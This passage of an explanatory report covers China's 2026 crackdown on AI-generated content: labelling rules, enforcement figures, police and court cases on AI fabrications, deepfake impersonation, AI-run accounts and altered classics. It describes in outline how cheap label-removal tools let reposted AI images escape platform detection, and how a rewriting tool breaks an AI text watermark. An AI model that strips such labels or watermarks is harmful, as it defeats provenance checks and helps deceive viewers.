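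### Breaches and the trade in label removal

The notice of April 30 names these labelling breaches:

- AI content with no explicit label
- explicit labels that are too small, too faint or in the wrong place
- files without the required metadata
- tutorials on removing labels
- tools and services that remove them

An inspector can measure whether a label is too small, but deciding whether it is too faint takes more judgment because the standard only requires legible type and sets no limit on transparency. White characters on a pale sky may breach the standard even if they are tall enough.

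The rules on removing labels are not entirely consistent. The labelling measures ban "malicious" deletion, alteration, forgery or hiding of labels and the supply of tools for these purposes. The older deep synthesis rules ban the removal of labels by technical means and do not mention malice. A shopkeeper who crops a generated picture to fit a banner and loses the label in the corner has a reasonable defence under the measures, but less clearly under the older rules. A seller who advertises a label remover has little defence under either.

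The measures set no penalties of their own and refer to other laws. Experts quoted in Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) wanted clearer penalties. Xinhua's reporters found label-removal tools selling on shopping and social media sites from 9.9 yuan (about $1.40), and custom services for thousands of yuan. App stores must check a generative app's labelling before listing it, and Huawei added a specific check for this during phase one. These checks do little about removal tools that people sell as files on second-hand marketplaces.

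### Enforcement before the campaign

By February 2026, Yu wrote, the main AI tools had labelled more than 150 billion items and the main social platforms had put notices on more than 220 million. The gap is mostly due to chatbot answers that nobody posted. It is more useful to compare the platforms' total with the more than one billion labelled files that the tools had supplied to users, of which it is about a fifth. That fraction isn't a detection rate, because many files are never posted and others appear in several posts.

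The CAC announced its first large set of penalties that month. TechNode reported action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) calls it the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory, and also names Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat among the platforms. If all the items came from the penalised accounts, an average of about 40 were removed per account, so many of the accounts probably published heavily.

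These figures cover more than missing labels. The violations included invented stories, impersonation of public figures and fake incidents, much of which would have been unlawful even with a label.

A separate drive on short videos shows routine enforcement more clearly. In March the CAC complained that platforms' differing standards let AI clips, staged scenes and disguised marketing go unlabelled (Yang, 2026, *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*). According to MLex's *China's platforms purge 37,000 noncompliant clips in content labeling crackdown* (2026), six large platforms removed over 37,000 videos, suspended over 3,400 accounts and labelled more than 600,000 videos over the previous month, or about sixteen videos labelled for each one removed.

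The ratio of labelled or corrected videos to removed videos was lower after the May rule. MLex's *China removes 241,000 mislabeled short videos in content-labeling crackdown* (2026) gives 1.27 million videos labelled or corrected by July 10, about five for each removal. Platforms may have become stricter or found worse videos. Both sets of figures include staged and marketing videos as well as AI content.

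In April the CAC moved from publishers to toolmakers. On April 28 it punished three services owned by ByteDance, the owner of Douyin, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*. They were Jianying, the Chinese version of CapCut; Catbox, which lets users create and talk to virtual characters; and Jimeng, an AI image site, known abroad as Dreamina, that also generates video. Local cyberspace offices summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Jiang's report mentions no fine against the company. Still, correcting a popular generator can improve the labels on millions of later files, which closing accounts would not do.

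On May 3, 2026, the CAC announced action against 98,000 "self-media" accounts, which individuals or small outfits run. The announcement, which China Daily covered, named three breaches: omitting AI labels, giving no source for news or policy information, and failing to mark fictional or staged content. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, an AI-written database entry, attributes all the cases to missing AI labels, but nobody has published the share that involved AI. It is also unclear when the count began. The CAC announced the total three days after the campaign started, so most of the cases are probably older than the campaign.

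### Labelled does not mean true

An AI label identifies the origin of content but does not show whether it is accurate. 环球网's *法治在线丨9月1日起 这些AI内容必须打标识* recounts a state television report, made before the measures took effect, on livestreams that sold chilli seeds. The background videos showed huge peppers hanging in neat rows. A security expert found signs of AI, including a person who stepped backwards through the plants. Most of the presenters told the reporter that buyers would get what they saw. If the videos had been labelled, viewers would have known that AI generated them, but the presenters' promise would still have been false.

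The deep synthesis rules forbid using AI to make or spread fake news, with no exception for labelled content. A clip of a bridge collapse that never happened can therefore break the rules even if it is labelled.

Accurate content can lack a label too. For example, an archive might use AI to remove scratches from a photograph of a railway station and publish it without a visible label. The deep synthesis rules cover image restoration, so the software should add an implicit label. Whether the photograph also needs an explicit label depends on whether the result could mislead people and whether the service significantly changes content. Removing scratches probably wouldn't require one, but inventing a face for a blurred passenger probably would.

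A platform may show the same notice in both cases. The values 1, 2 and 3 indicate how sure someone is that AI was involved, but none shows how much AI contributed. Viewers of the cleaned photograph could wrongly conclude that AI had invented the station.

Human writing that AI has lightly edited raises a similar problem. Suppose a journalist writes an article, checks every fact and asks a chatbot to fix the commas. The deep synthesis rules cover tools that edit text as well as tools that write it, and neither those rules nor the labelling measures set a minimum share of AI work. The journalist could still reasonably argue that her article is not "generated" content. If she labels it anyway, readers may trust it less than it deserves. If she pastes it into a website as plain text, the metadata will be lost.

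The CAC's enforcement extends beyond harmful deception. Its examples in May included unlabelled videos of dogs cooking and of primates protecting their young from crocodiles. Few adults would believe the cooking videos, but the primate videos could pass for wildlife footage, so the case for labelling them is stronger even though they harm nobody in particular.

### How well labels survive

In June 2026, reporters from the Guangzhou newspaper *Southern Metropolis Daily* tested whether cheap tools for removing AI labels could evade detection on Chinese social platforms (尹, 2026, *几块钱抹掉AI生成图水印绕过平台！去AI标识工具藏风险*). They generated pictures of handmade jewellery and posted the originals from test accounts without declaring that they were AI-generated. Every platform they used detected the AI content within ten minutes and added a notice. When they processed the same pictures with two purchased tools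 and a subscription app and posted them again, the notices no longer appeared, even on a picture that had carried a visible "AI-generated" mark. Within days, the reporters' fake jewellery brand had a few followers, and someone had asked how to buy the earrings.

Posting the same pictures before and after processing was a sensible control because it showed that the platforms could recognise the originals. But the test used only a few sets of pictures, so it proves that removal can work but does not establish a failure rate. Experts told the newspaper that platforms mostly rely on metadata for the first check, because examining every picture in detail would need many more servers and slow uploads. Zheng Jianpeng, technical director of a compliance company, called the tools crude and said that they would not remove a genuine hidden watermark, which the CAC left optional.

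The problem also exists outside China. Indicator's *AI labels* page reports that its March 2026 audit of three generators and five social media platforms found multiple gaps in labelling.

Text is harder still to mark, since pasting it elsewhere removes the metadata. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, began to address this in August 2026 with a statistical watermark, described in IT之家's *Anthropic推出AI文本水印后，各类去水印工具开始涌现* (2026). The model's word choices form a slight pattern that software can detect but readers don't notice, and copying the text preserves it. Within days Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur, released a free tool that rewrites text to break the pattern. He built the first version in about five hours and doesn't guarantee that it removes every watermark. He objects that the method treats authorship as all or nothing, so a person's own text could carry the mark after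 light editing by Claude. Anthropic replied that the watermark is not meant to establish authorship.

Anthropic introduced the watermark to meet its commitments under the European Union's AI Act. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark AI output in a form that software can detect, and requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. Unlike the Chinese measures, the article exempts AI that only assists with standard editing and does not require social platforms to check the metadata of each upload. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, and Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing* described advertisers' lawyers preparing for it. The European Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add machine-readable marks, so the August date may not have applied to all of them.

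### Whether labels change beliefs

The Chinese evidence is favourable but limited. Yu cites a survey taken a month after the measures took effect, in which 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% thought that labels helped them recognise AI content. He gives no sample size, and the survey came from the secretariat of the committee that wrote the practical guides to labelling. It also asked people what they thought of labels but did not test whether they could tell true from false.

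Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University, cited by Xinhua, found that users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content had risen by nearly 40% since the rules took effect. The figure doesn't separate doubt about false content from doubt about accurate reports, so the rise isn't necessarily an improvement. The researchers also reported a more concrete benefit from implicit labels. In one cross-border investigation of AI-made fake news, investigators traced those responsible in 12 hours, compared with an earlier average of 72.

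International research on AI labels is mixed. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian university, summarises studies in which labels made people more sceptical of articles and less willing to share them. Other studies found that labels had little effect on how persuasive an article was. In one recent experiment, people kept relying on what they had seen in a deepfake video even after learning that it was fake.

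Explanations given in advance seem to work more reliably than labelling, which Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* calls "trickier". The article cites a review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, which found that short explanations of how AI produces content and why it makes errors reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person given an explanation would be more sceptical than about 57% to 67% of those who were not.

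RMIT also relays a warning about a "boomerang effect", in which people who are used to labels may assume that anything without one is real. In August 2025, Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou, posted an unlabelled AI video of a new Maybach and received congratulations and requests for loans. He told Xinhua that nobody would have believed the video if he had posted it a month later, under the labelling rules. A similar video that has lost its label might now be more convincing than his was, because viewers expect AI videos to have one.

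## False information, impersonation and automated accounts

Three of the seven points in phase two concern deception: false information, impersonation and water armies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gives examples for each point but no general definition, and the criteria differ from one example to another. The table is based on GMT8 Press's translation of the notice.

| Point | Conduct | What the wording turns on |
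|---|---|---|
| False information | Rumours about politics, policy, daily life, foreign relations or emergencies | Falsity |
| False information | Hyping an emergency, or inventing its causes, details or later developments | Malice in the hyping, falsity in the invention |
| False information | Fake announcements or news in the name of a Party body, government office or news outlet | False identity |
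| False information | Claims in professional fields such as medicine, law, finance and education | No verification, or an obvious conflict with science |
| Impersonation | Using a public figure's face or voice to spread false statements | Deception |
| Impersonation | Synthetic content that attacks or belittles someone | Harm to reputation |
| Impersonation | Pictures and videos with public figures, including intimate ones | No permission |
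| Impersonation | "Resurrecting" the dead | "Improper" use, which the CAC does not define |
| Water armies | Accounts that AI registers and runs in imitation of people | Pretence of being human |
| Water armies | Mass-produced, near-identical posts | Volume and low quality |
| Water armies | Fake traffic, steered comments, manufactured trending topics | Faked popularity |

These differences can shift the burden of proof to a post's author. An inspector needs to know whether a factory exploded before removing a post about the explosion as a rumour, but can remove a medical post as unverified knowing only that no recognised source supports it.

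There is a case for requiring verification in medicine, where a fake cure can hurt people quickly and few readers can check the claim. But a patient who uses a chatbot to help describe a side effect her doctor has never heard of may be right, even though her claim is unverified when she posts it. Share price forecasts are even harder to verify, since nobody can check one until its date has passed. The CAC does not specify who should verify claims or how much evidence is enough.

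The notice mentions malice in only one of its examples of false information, hyping an emergency. Someone who honestly misreads a new pension rule and posts an AI-written summary of it could therefore be in breach. Whether that person is penalized depends on the law that the police or a court applies.

### Police cases

Most of the detailed cases of false information from 2026 come from the police, who act under their own powers and not as part of the CAC's campaign. In one case, a woman surnamed Dong in Shehong, Sichuan, had joined online groups that shared tips on making money from AI-written posts. Jiang (2026) reports in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* that she asked ByteDance's chatbot Doubao for a recent news story about a brave act. She wanted a sensational headline but told the chatbot that the story had to be true and based on verifiable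 evidence.

Doubao generated a story about a drunken man who attacked passers-by with a knife and a supermarket employee who subdued him. Dong posted it on Toutiao, ByteDance's news platform. Police noticed the post during a routine online patrol, established that no such attack had happened, and gave her an administrative penalty for fabricating and spreading false information. She had been posting similar content for nearly a year and had earned 15 yuan (about $2.20).

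The police accepted that Dong had believed the chatbot but still treated her as the fabricator, apparently because they regarded the chatbot as her tool. This could matter a great deal in a more serious case. According to the police's summary of the Criminal Law, people may be punished for fabricating and spreading a false report of an emergency, epidemic, disaster or police incident, or for knowingly spreading one, if it seriously disrupts public order. Someone who innocently publishes a false report made up by her own chatbot may therefore lack the defence that seems available to someone who innocently repeats another person's. No criminal court considered the question in Dong's case.

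Dong wanted sensational stories, posted in bulk for money and apparently checked nothing, so her case is not an ideal test of honest error. But punishing her does not make Doubao less likely to produce another false story, and Jiang mentions no action against ByteDance.

Intent is less of a problem in the cases that Shanxi province's cyberspace office published the same month. An employee surnamed Zhao in Datong used AI to make text and video claiming that a workshop explosion had burned a worker's entire face. The company had had no accident, and the police gave Zhao an administrative penalty. Others had faked a fire at a concert venue in Taiyuan and a traffic accident with three deaths.

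On August 18 the cybersecurity arm of the Ministry of Public Security released 14 cases of rumours that harmed businesses. According to Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026), several involved AI:

- In Shangqiu, Henan, a man surnamed Xue made a fake video of a car crash and posted it on Douyin.
- In Hechi, Guangxi, a man surnamed Yu made fake videos of a crash involving a branded vehicle and the head of a company, in order to attract followers.
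- In Yangzhou, Jiangsu, a man falsely claimed that a company's genuine video of a drifting car was AI-generated. He also claimed that a self-driving vehicle had hit a sanitation worker.

Most of the people in the 14 cases received administrative penalties, and one faced criminal charges. The report does not identify which one.

The notice's wording does not cover the Yangzhou case, because the man apparently did not use AI to make anything. His claim about the drifting car was still an AI-related deception, and such deceptions get easier as AI videos improve and people grow used to doubting real ones. The police could act because their rules on rumours apply whether or not someone uses AI.

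The same was true of cases the ministry released on June 15. Global Times' *Authorities release typical cases in crackdown on online rumors* (2026) describes a man surnamed Huang who used AI to fake interviews with police officers for business promotion. But another user simply put a false caption about organ harvesting on a real photograph of medical staff treating a patient. Both received administrative penalties.

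On August 4, the CAC announced measures against accounts that had infringed the rights of businesses and entrepreneurs, according to MLex's *China cracks down on online accounts undermining business, entrepreneurs* (2026). The measures followed a separate Qinglang campaign on the online business environment.

### Military content and the CAC's own examples

The best-known cases of June 2026 came not from the AI campaign but from a separate 2026 campaign on military-related content, in which military authorities work alongside the CAC. Jiang (2026) reports in *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* that on June 9 the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to spread false military information. The AI campaign was then still in its first phase.

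Some of the content was false. One story featured a weeping pregnant woman whose husband had died on a military mission, with a request to like and share. Another, described in the Chinese text of the announcement, advertised a supplement with a story about a child who grew taller and got into a military academy. Global Times' *PLA media exposes AI-generated military disinformation with online accounts penalized* (2026) also mentions a video of an invented Chinese war correspondent at the front.

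False information is a weaker explanation for the other cases. One account showed people in uniform dancing provocatively while holding merit certificates, and others made spoof videos of the defence ministry's spokesperson and of a well-known female pilot. Viewers could probably tell that the spoofs were jokes. The authorities objected that the accounts damaged the image of the military and its personnel, which is a complaint about respect. They said they had penalised the accounts but did not say how. On November 6, two months after the four-month AI campaign ended, the CAC publicised the closure of more military-themed accounts, some of which had used AI to make false information, as IT之家 reported.

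The cases that do belong to the AI campaign are in the CAC's September 2 statement, which gives much less detail. For false information, it lists accounts on Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu, Douyin and WeChat and describes their content collectively: fake disaster scenes and rescues, invented social news, superstitious material, and digital humans that sold goods with false claims and misled older people. The CAC wrote that the platforms or authorities had dealt with the accounts "according to law and agreement" (presumably the platform's contract with its users). It did not specify whether each account was closed or received a lighter penalty, such as a week of reduced traffic.

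None of these examples concerns politics, public policy or foreign relations, although those subjects are near the top of the notice's list. The CAC chose the examples, so the absence of those subjects is weak evidence about what platforms removed.

### The duty to verify in court

In a civil case, a Beijing court took a position close to that of the Shehong police. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), an internet user had published AI-generated videos falsely claiming that a dead livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work, suffered from insomnia and anxiety, and been under pressure to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its own reputation.

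The user blamed the AI, but the court rejected this defence and held that people must verify AI-generated content before they publish it. It also found that the user had neither labelled the videos nor cited sources, and ordered an apology and compensation. Neither China Daily nor MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) gives the amount of compensation.

China Daily presented the case in July as support for the crackdown on AI abuse, but the court had ruled in March, before the campaign began. The ruling is also narrower than the notice. The user's failure to check helped establish fault, but the agency had complained about false claims that hurt it. The user would presumably have had a much better defence if the unchecked claims had been true. Under the notice's wording on medicine or finance, the lack of verification could be enough by itself.

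Developers have a lighter duty than users who publish. *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) describes a case in which a Mr. Liang asked a chatbot about a Chinese university. The chatbot invented a campus, repeated the claim when he objected, and even promised compensation. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the chatbot's answers as a service, not as a product with its own liability.

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, adopted a similar division on September 7, 2026, in 24 provisions on AI disputes. The lawyer Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that they guide courts in applying existing law and that judges take such documents seriously. A person who sues over harm from AI must generally prove that the defendant was at fault. A provider may be liable if it receives proper notice of infringing content and does not act promptly. Lv (2026) reports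 in *China’s Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* that Si Yanli of the court's research office argued that providers can hardly foresee what users will type or review every result.

The argument for this division is that the user decides whether to publish. That argument is weaker when the user has no practical way to tell that the information is made up. Dong could have searched for local news of a knife attack, but an ordinary person who receives a fluent summary of a court judgment, with a case number, may not know where to look up the case.

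### Faces and voices

The CAC's September examples of impersonation were accounts on Douyin, Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and WeChat that had swapped in the faces or voices of public figures to make vulgar dances and scenes of hugging and kissing, which they used for marketing. These cases are clear-cut because the public figures had presumably not agreed and the accounts wanted to profit.

The notice also covers pictures that deceive nobody and earn nothing. If a fan generates a picture of herself beside a singer and sends it to friends who know it is fake, the wording still applies because it requires only that she lacks the singer's permission. The wording on intimate pictures is narrower and mentions only public figures, so a fake nude of a classmate would have to count as content that attacks or defames "others". The tool that made it would come under the separate point on "one-click undressing".

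Under the September guidance from China's top court, anyone who uses AI to create a recognisable copy of another person's likeness or voice without consent, for use or publication, infringes that person's rights. Someone who faces serious and irreversible harm, such as from false sexual claims made with an altered image, can ask for an injunction before the case is decided, according to Newsgd's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes*. If sellers impersonate a celebrity in a livestream and this amounts to fraud, their customers can seek punitive damages.

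The actress Dilraba Dilmurat sued two companies after finding her features on a character in a short drama. The Beijing Internet Court ordered both to apologise publicly and compensate her, according to *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute* (Cao, 2026). Chambers (2026) notes that the court did not require an exact replica. In an earlier case, the claimant was known only within the education industry, but this was enough because people in that field were likely to connect the likeness with the claimant.

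Some defendants have argued that they swapped faces for fun, not profit. Zhao Qi, the judge in the actress's case, told China Daily (2026) that the crucial distinction is between personal use and public distribution. Later guidance from the Supreme People's Court seems stricter, since it covers "use or public disclosure". But someone who makes a face swap and never shows it to anyone is unlikely to be sued.

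Platforms look for impersonation partly by comparing uploads with libraries of faces and voiceprints, which they expanded during phase two, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The method can only recognise people who are in the library, so it probably works better for film stars than for private individuals.

### Accounts that AI runs

"AI hosting" (AI托管) means handing a social media account over to software. The software writes and publishes posts, and may also answer comments, send private messages and chat in groups. Hosting became easier in early 2026 with the spread of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

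Operators can make money by building up an account's apparent popularity, then selling the account or using it to promote products and courses. *Platforms tighten rules on AI-generated content* (Li, 2026) cites a Securities Daily report describing a grey market in creating, "nurturing" and reselling such accounts. The CAC's notice covers the illegal trade in accounts as well as their use.

Large platforms restricted AI account hosting before the campaign started. Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, announced its rules on March 10. According to Li's *RedNote targets AI-run accounts with new governance rules* (2026), the platform bans an account if hosting tools register it, run it and handle its interactions, or if they generate and publish all its public posts. An account that uses such tools occasionally gets a warning or reaches fewer readers. TechNode's *Xiaohongshu targets AI managed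 accounts in push to clean up content* (2026) also lists fake product endorsements, account trading and attempts to evade detection among the platform's targets.

WeChat followed on March 27 with a broader rule for its public accounts, which work somewhat like newsletters. The rule covers content that AI generates, rewrites, stitches together or reposts without meaningful human input, as well as bulk publishing by script, according to City News Service's *WeChat Tightens Curbs on AI-Generated Content After Viral Income Claim* (2026). WeChat also banned tutorials and services for automated publishing. Penalties range from reduced traffic to a permanent ban.

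WeChat's older guidelines targeted low-quality and undisclosed AI content. The new rule targets what Zheng (2026), in *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside*, calls "automated, non-human creation", which covers more than deception. Suppose a public account uses a script to publish accurate earthquake alerts under the name "Automatic Earthquake Alerts". It does not pretend to be a person, so it hardly looks like a water army under the CAC's notice, but the WeChat rule appears to forbid it. However, a marketing firm whose employee glances at each of 200 AI-written articles before publishing them could argue that it had supplied human input.

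The public debate about WeChat's rule began with a claim that a couple earned 2 million yuan a year from an AI-run account. City News Service reports that most of the money came from 299-yuan deposits paid by users or trainees, not from advertising. Dong, who had learned the method from others, made 15 yuan. Teaching the method seems to earn much more than posting, so rules against tutorials may discourage AI-run accounts more than removing individual posts does.

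Platforms' published totals provide little information about hosting. Toutiao removed more than 2.6 million pieces of low-quality AI content in 2025, but a person can also produce such content by writing a prompt and posting the result by hand, as Dong did. Douyin acted against 14,000 accounts in early 2026 for vulgar or otherwise rule-breaking AI content.

In September the CAC named three accounts, on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, under the heading of water armies. The accounts had directed users to hosting software, simulated real people's posts and comments, and produced large amounts of near-identical text. The statement includes no example of a manufactured trending topic or a campaign to steer opinion, which are the uses of a water army that would most harm public debate. Each comment in such a campaign might be true or a matter of taste, but readers would be misled about how many people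 agree. To detect this, an inspector would need data on logins, devices and timing, which platforms have and the public does not.

### An eyewitness, a satirist and a family

A woman who sees a bus hit a bridge might post about it before any official has commented. If she uploads her own footage and writes the text herself, the post falls outside the AI campaign, though the police can still act against false rumours. If she uses a chatbot to tidy her sentences, the post involves AI, but the report is still true. The notice's wording on unverified claims covers professional fields, not accidents, so her post does not appear to break its rules.

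A platform moderator may not see it that way, because the witness's post could look much like Dong's. On May 14 the CAC published a guide to rumours that encourages people to check information with official sources, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published guide to online rumour debunking* (2026). This advice is sensible for readers, but it does not help a witness who knows about the crash before officials do. A cautious moderator who follows it will hold back true reports in the first hours, when people nearby most need them.

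In the Shehong and Datong cases, police first established that the event had not happened. That standard is fair if officials investigate honestly, but it offers less protection if they have reason to hide the accident. An honest miscount of the injured should not amount to "fabricating" details, although Dong's case suggests that good faith may not be enough. The woman takes a much greater risk if she has no photograph and asks an image tool to make one. The bus really crashed, but the tool will invent the damage and the victims, and labeling the image would not make those details true.

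In a hypothetical case, a comedian makes an AI video in which a famous businessman sings about his own bonus, with "AI-generated satire" on screen throughout. The label is a good defence against the charge of deceiving viewers with false statements, but it doesn't help against the charge of attacking or belittling someone, which applies whether or not anyone believes the video. The comedian also lacks the businessman's consent to use his face and voice, and the reports on the top court's guidance mention no exception for parody.

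The video is therefore risky even if it is gentle, and riskier if its subject represents the state. In their account of the spoofs of the defence ministry's spokesperson, the military authorities did not say whether the spoofs were labelled, and their complaint about the military's image would apply either way. The comedian would be safer with a written sketch that uses no one's likeness, as long as it is not written as a fake government announcement.

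**A private avatar of the dead.** A widow uses her husband's photographs and voice messages to make an avatar that she talks to at home. The CAC objects only to "improper" resurrection and to abuse of the dead person's information, which implies that it considers some uses proper. The top court's guidance also supports her, because it lets close relatives sue if an unauthorised avatar infringes the dead person's name, likeness or reputation, and here the close relatives wanted the avatar. Huang's *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection* says the technology meets needs such as emotional connection and preserving memory, but warns of dependence and of risks to privacy and dignity.

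Her position changes if she posts the avatar to sell funeral services, or if her husband's parents object. The outcome is less clear if the family uses it to telephone his grandmother, who has not heard that he is dead. The call is private, and every relative who knows about it may have agreed out of kindness, but it uses a cloned voice to deceive a living person. The notice does not specify whether that makes the resurrection improper.

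## "Digital swill" and altered classics

The first point of phase two can cover videos that deceive no one. An AI clip of Guan Yu, a late Han dynasty general, firing a machine gun will fool few adults, but the CAC objects to such clips because they distort a classic. The same point also lists "digital swill", a much wider category.

### The term

Xinhua's English service translates 数字泔水 as "digital swill", which keeps the reference to pig feed that "digital garbage" loses. A news aggregator used "digital slop" in *China Cracks Down on AI Abuse and 'Digital Slop' Across Major Models*. That is also close to the Chinese, but readers may confuse it with "AI slop", an English term with a different meaning.

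It is unclear who coined the Chinese term. The notice seems to contain its earliest traceable official use, but the CAC may well have adapted a popular insult. Chinese slang already called good entertainment "fine bran", a better class of animal feed, and bad entertainment could be 电子泔水, "electronic swill". In January 2026, an essay printed with People's Daily Overseas Edition's *“AI魔改”红线不能踩* (2026) used "fine bran" for the television dramas its author had watched as a child. In November, *让无数老外都上瘾的短剧 真的是电子泔水么* (2026), published by the technology site 快科技, asked whether short dramas that had hooked countless foreigners deserved to be called "electronic swill".

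### Three tests

The notice lists three faults of digital swill: muddled logic, empty or wrong values, and distorted cultural understanding. GMT8 Press's English translation has an "or" in the list, so one fault might be enough. Xinhua's English version, "muddled logic, harmful values, and distorted cultural narratives", could mean that content needs all three, and it omits empty values. A confused but harmless cooking video would be swill on the first reading but not on the second. The CAC's September statement, which Xinhua published in Chinese, does not make clear how many faults are needed.

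**Muddled logic** is a complaint about how well content is made. If an AI-generated article recommends a medicine in one paragraph and warns against it in another, most readers will agree that the article is bad, whatever their politics, and an inspector can point to the contradiction. The test works less well for surreal comedy or dream sequences, where the confusion is deliberate.

**Empty or wrong values** covers two complaints: that content has no message, and that it has a bad one. Taken literally, "empty" describes much light entertainment, probably including the content showing dogs cooking dinner that the CAC criticised in May for lacking labels.

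The most useful guide to what counts as "wrong" is a set of cases from the National Radio and Television Administration, the broadcasting regulator, which People's Daily published on November 28 in *涉暴力恐怖、AI魔改......这些治理典型案例公布* (2026). Xiaohongshu acted against a short drama that promoted the worship of money, and Bilibili against one with an unhealthy view of love and marriage. The short-drama platform Hongguo put several production companies under stricter review for plots that seriously violated family ethics. These cases come from a different regulator and may not all involve AI. Still, they suggest that platforms judge values by the moral of a story, so a drama about a woman who marries for money would presumably be safer if the marriage made her unhappy.

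The notice's wording on **distorted cultural understanding** seems to cover both factual errors, such as attributing a Tang poem to a Song poet, and interpretations that a historian could dispute but not prove wrong, such as presenting Confucius as a snob.

Of the three tests, therefore, only muddled logic concerns quality in the ordinary sense. A beautifully animated and carefully argued film can still fail the other two, and the definition makes no allowance for its maker's skill.

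The CAC's examples do little to narrow the category. In September it put altered classics and digital swill under one heading, and all the accounts it described there had altered classic novels such as *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, overturning the characters' personalities and inventing crude, sensational plots to attract traffic. The statement gives no example of digital swill that does not involve the classics, which is the larger and vaguer part of the category.

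### How swill differs from slop

English definitions of "AI slop" depend mostly on how people make and spread the content. The encyclopedia article *AI slop* defines it as AI content that seems to lack effort, quality or meaning and that people produce in high volume for attention or money. The software developer Simon Willison uses a stricter definition, content that is "both unrequested and unreviewed". Bloomberg Government's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026) emphasises attention-seeking and mass production with little human supervision. Merriam-Webster and the American Dialect Society chose "slop" as their word of the year for 2025.

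Suppose someone has a chatbot write 500 articles on how to clean a kettle and posts them all without reading them. The articles are slop by any of these definitions, even if every one is accurate. They are not obviously digital swill, because the advice is coherent and has nothing to do with culture. The notice instead covers mass-produced, repetitive content under water armies. If an animator spent a year making an AI film about a happy swindler, nobody would call it slop, but a moderator could find its values wrong.

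The distinction matters for enforcement. Platforms can measure volume by counting an account's posts and comparing one text with another, but to judge whether a video's values are empty, they have to rely on a moderator's opinion or on a model trained on such opinions.

Chinese research on the subject is closer to the English idea. In *从"负能"到"赋能"* (2026), Liu Xiaochen, Deng Lingfei, Wu Xianjiao and a colleague study what they call "pollution" by AI-generated content, the wide spread of low-quality AI material through the content economy. They describe an "empowerment paradox", in which the advantages that help people create also encourage poor work. The paper traces this from a stimulus through a person's psychological state to a response, first for the tools' users and then for the effects on the content economy.

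Liu and colleagues also assess platforms' current measures and recommend "nudges", small changes in how a service presents choices. For example, a platform might ask someone about to publish a tenth AI video in one day to watch it through first. The creator still decides whether to publish, and the platform doesn't have to judge the video's values. The paper is mainly theoretical, so it is more useful for explaining why people make poor AI content than for estimating how much harm the content does.

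### What counts as altering a classic

The Chinese word for these remakes is 魔改 (mogai), literally "magic alteration", though the first character can also mean "demon". The notice covers the distortion or "deconstruction" of traditional culture and of historical figures and anecdotes. It also covers AI remakes of classic books, films and television series if the remakes add vulgar or violent material, mock the spirit of the work or subvert its important characters.

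Ordinary fan remixes, called 二创 ("second creation"), are meant to remain legal. The state broadcaster CCTV tried to explain the difference in October, in a report that IT之家 relayed. The problem, in CCTV's view, is neither AI nor remixing but the 魔. Yu Yongjie, in the commentary *“魔改”泛滥，用顶尖算力制造文化垃圾？* (2026), and China Economic Weekly's *AI魔改经典名著，在挖谁的根？* (2026) each draw the line somewhere else:

| Source | Acceptable remake | Altered classic |
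|---|---|---|
| CCTV | Grows out of knowledge and love of the original | "Ruins childhoods" and erodes respect for the work's spirit |
| Yu | A complete work of art with ideas of its own | Treats the characters as toys and expresses no ideas, or hides bad values |
| China Economic Weekly | Respects the original's spirit and builds on an understanding of it | Keeps only the names and faces |

These tests can give different results for the same video. A fan who makes two tragic lovers box each other may satisfy CCTV because her joke comes from affection, but she has overturned both characters. A satirist with a serious argument against the novel meets Yu's requirement of having his own ideas but does not respect the original's spirit. Inspectors also cannot directly tell whether a creator loves the book.

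Putting classical figures in a modern setting evidently isn't a violation in itself. In July, during the campaign, 新榜's *超10亿次播放，用AI打开人文经典，如何成抖音创作新风口？* (2026) reported that AI videos based on the classics had passed a billion plays on Douyin. In one popular example, *翻山* ("Crossing Mountains"), Confucius and three great writers of the Tang and Song dynasties visit a little girl in glasses and take turns answering her question.

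People's Daily Overseas Edition mentioned a clip at the start of its report on altered classics in which Zhuge Liang, the strategist of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, denounces the minister Wang Lang in front of two armies. The scene follows the novel, except that he speaks fluent English. It is hard to see why this would damage the original more than a video of Confucius meeting a modern child, unless the difference is that the Confucius video is educational and the Zhuge Liang clip is only a joke.

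### The broadcasting regulator's action

The National Radio and Television Administration, China's broadcasting regulator, addressed AI-altered content before the CAC did. In December 2024 it told video platforms to set up workable procedures for reviewing such content and to adjust their recommendation algorithms so that infringing videos reached fewer people.

On January 1, 2026, the regulator began a month-long nationwide campaign against "subversive" tampering, "demonic" deconstruction and vulgar adaptation. The campaign protected television dramas based on the four great classical novels (*Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, *Water Margin*, *Journey to the West* and *Dream of the Red Chamber*), as well as those about historical or revolutionary subjects, heroes and model citizens. It also targeted disturbing remakes of children's cartoons.

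People's Daily Overseas Edition gave examples of what was circulating:

- Guan Yu and his sworn brother Zhang Fei open fire with machine guns.
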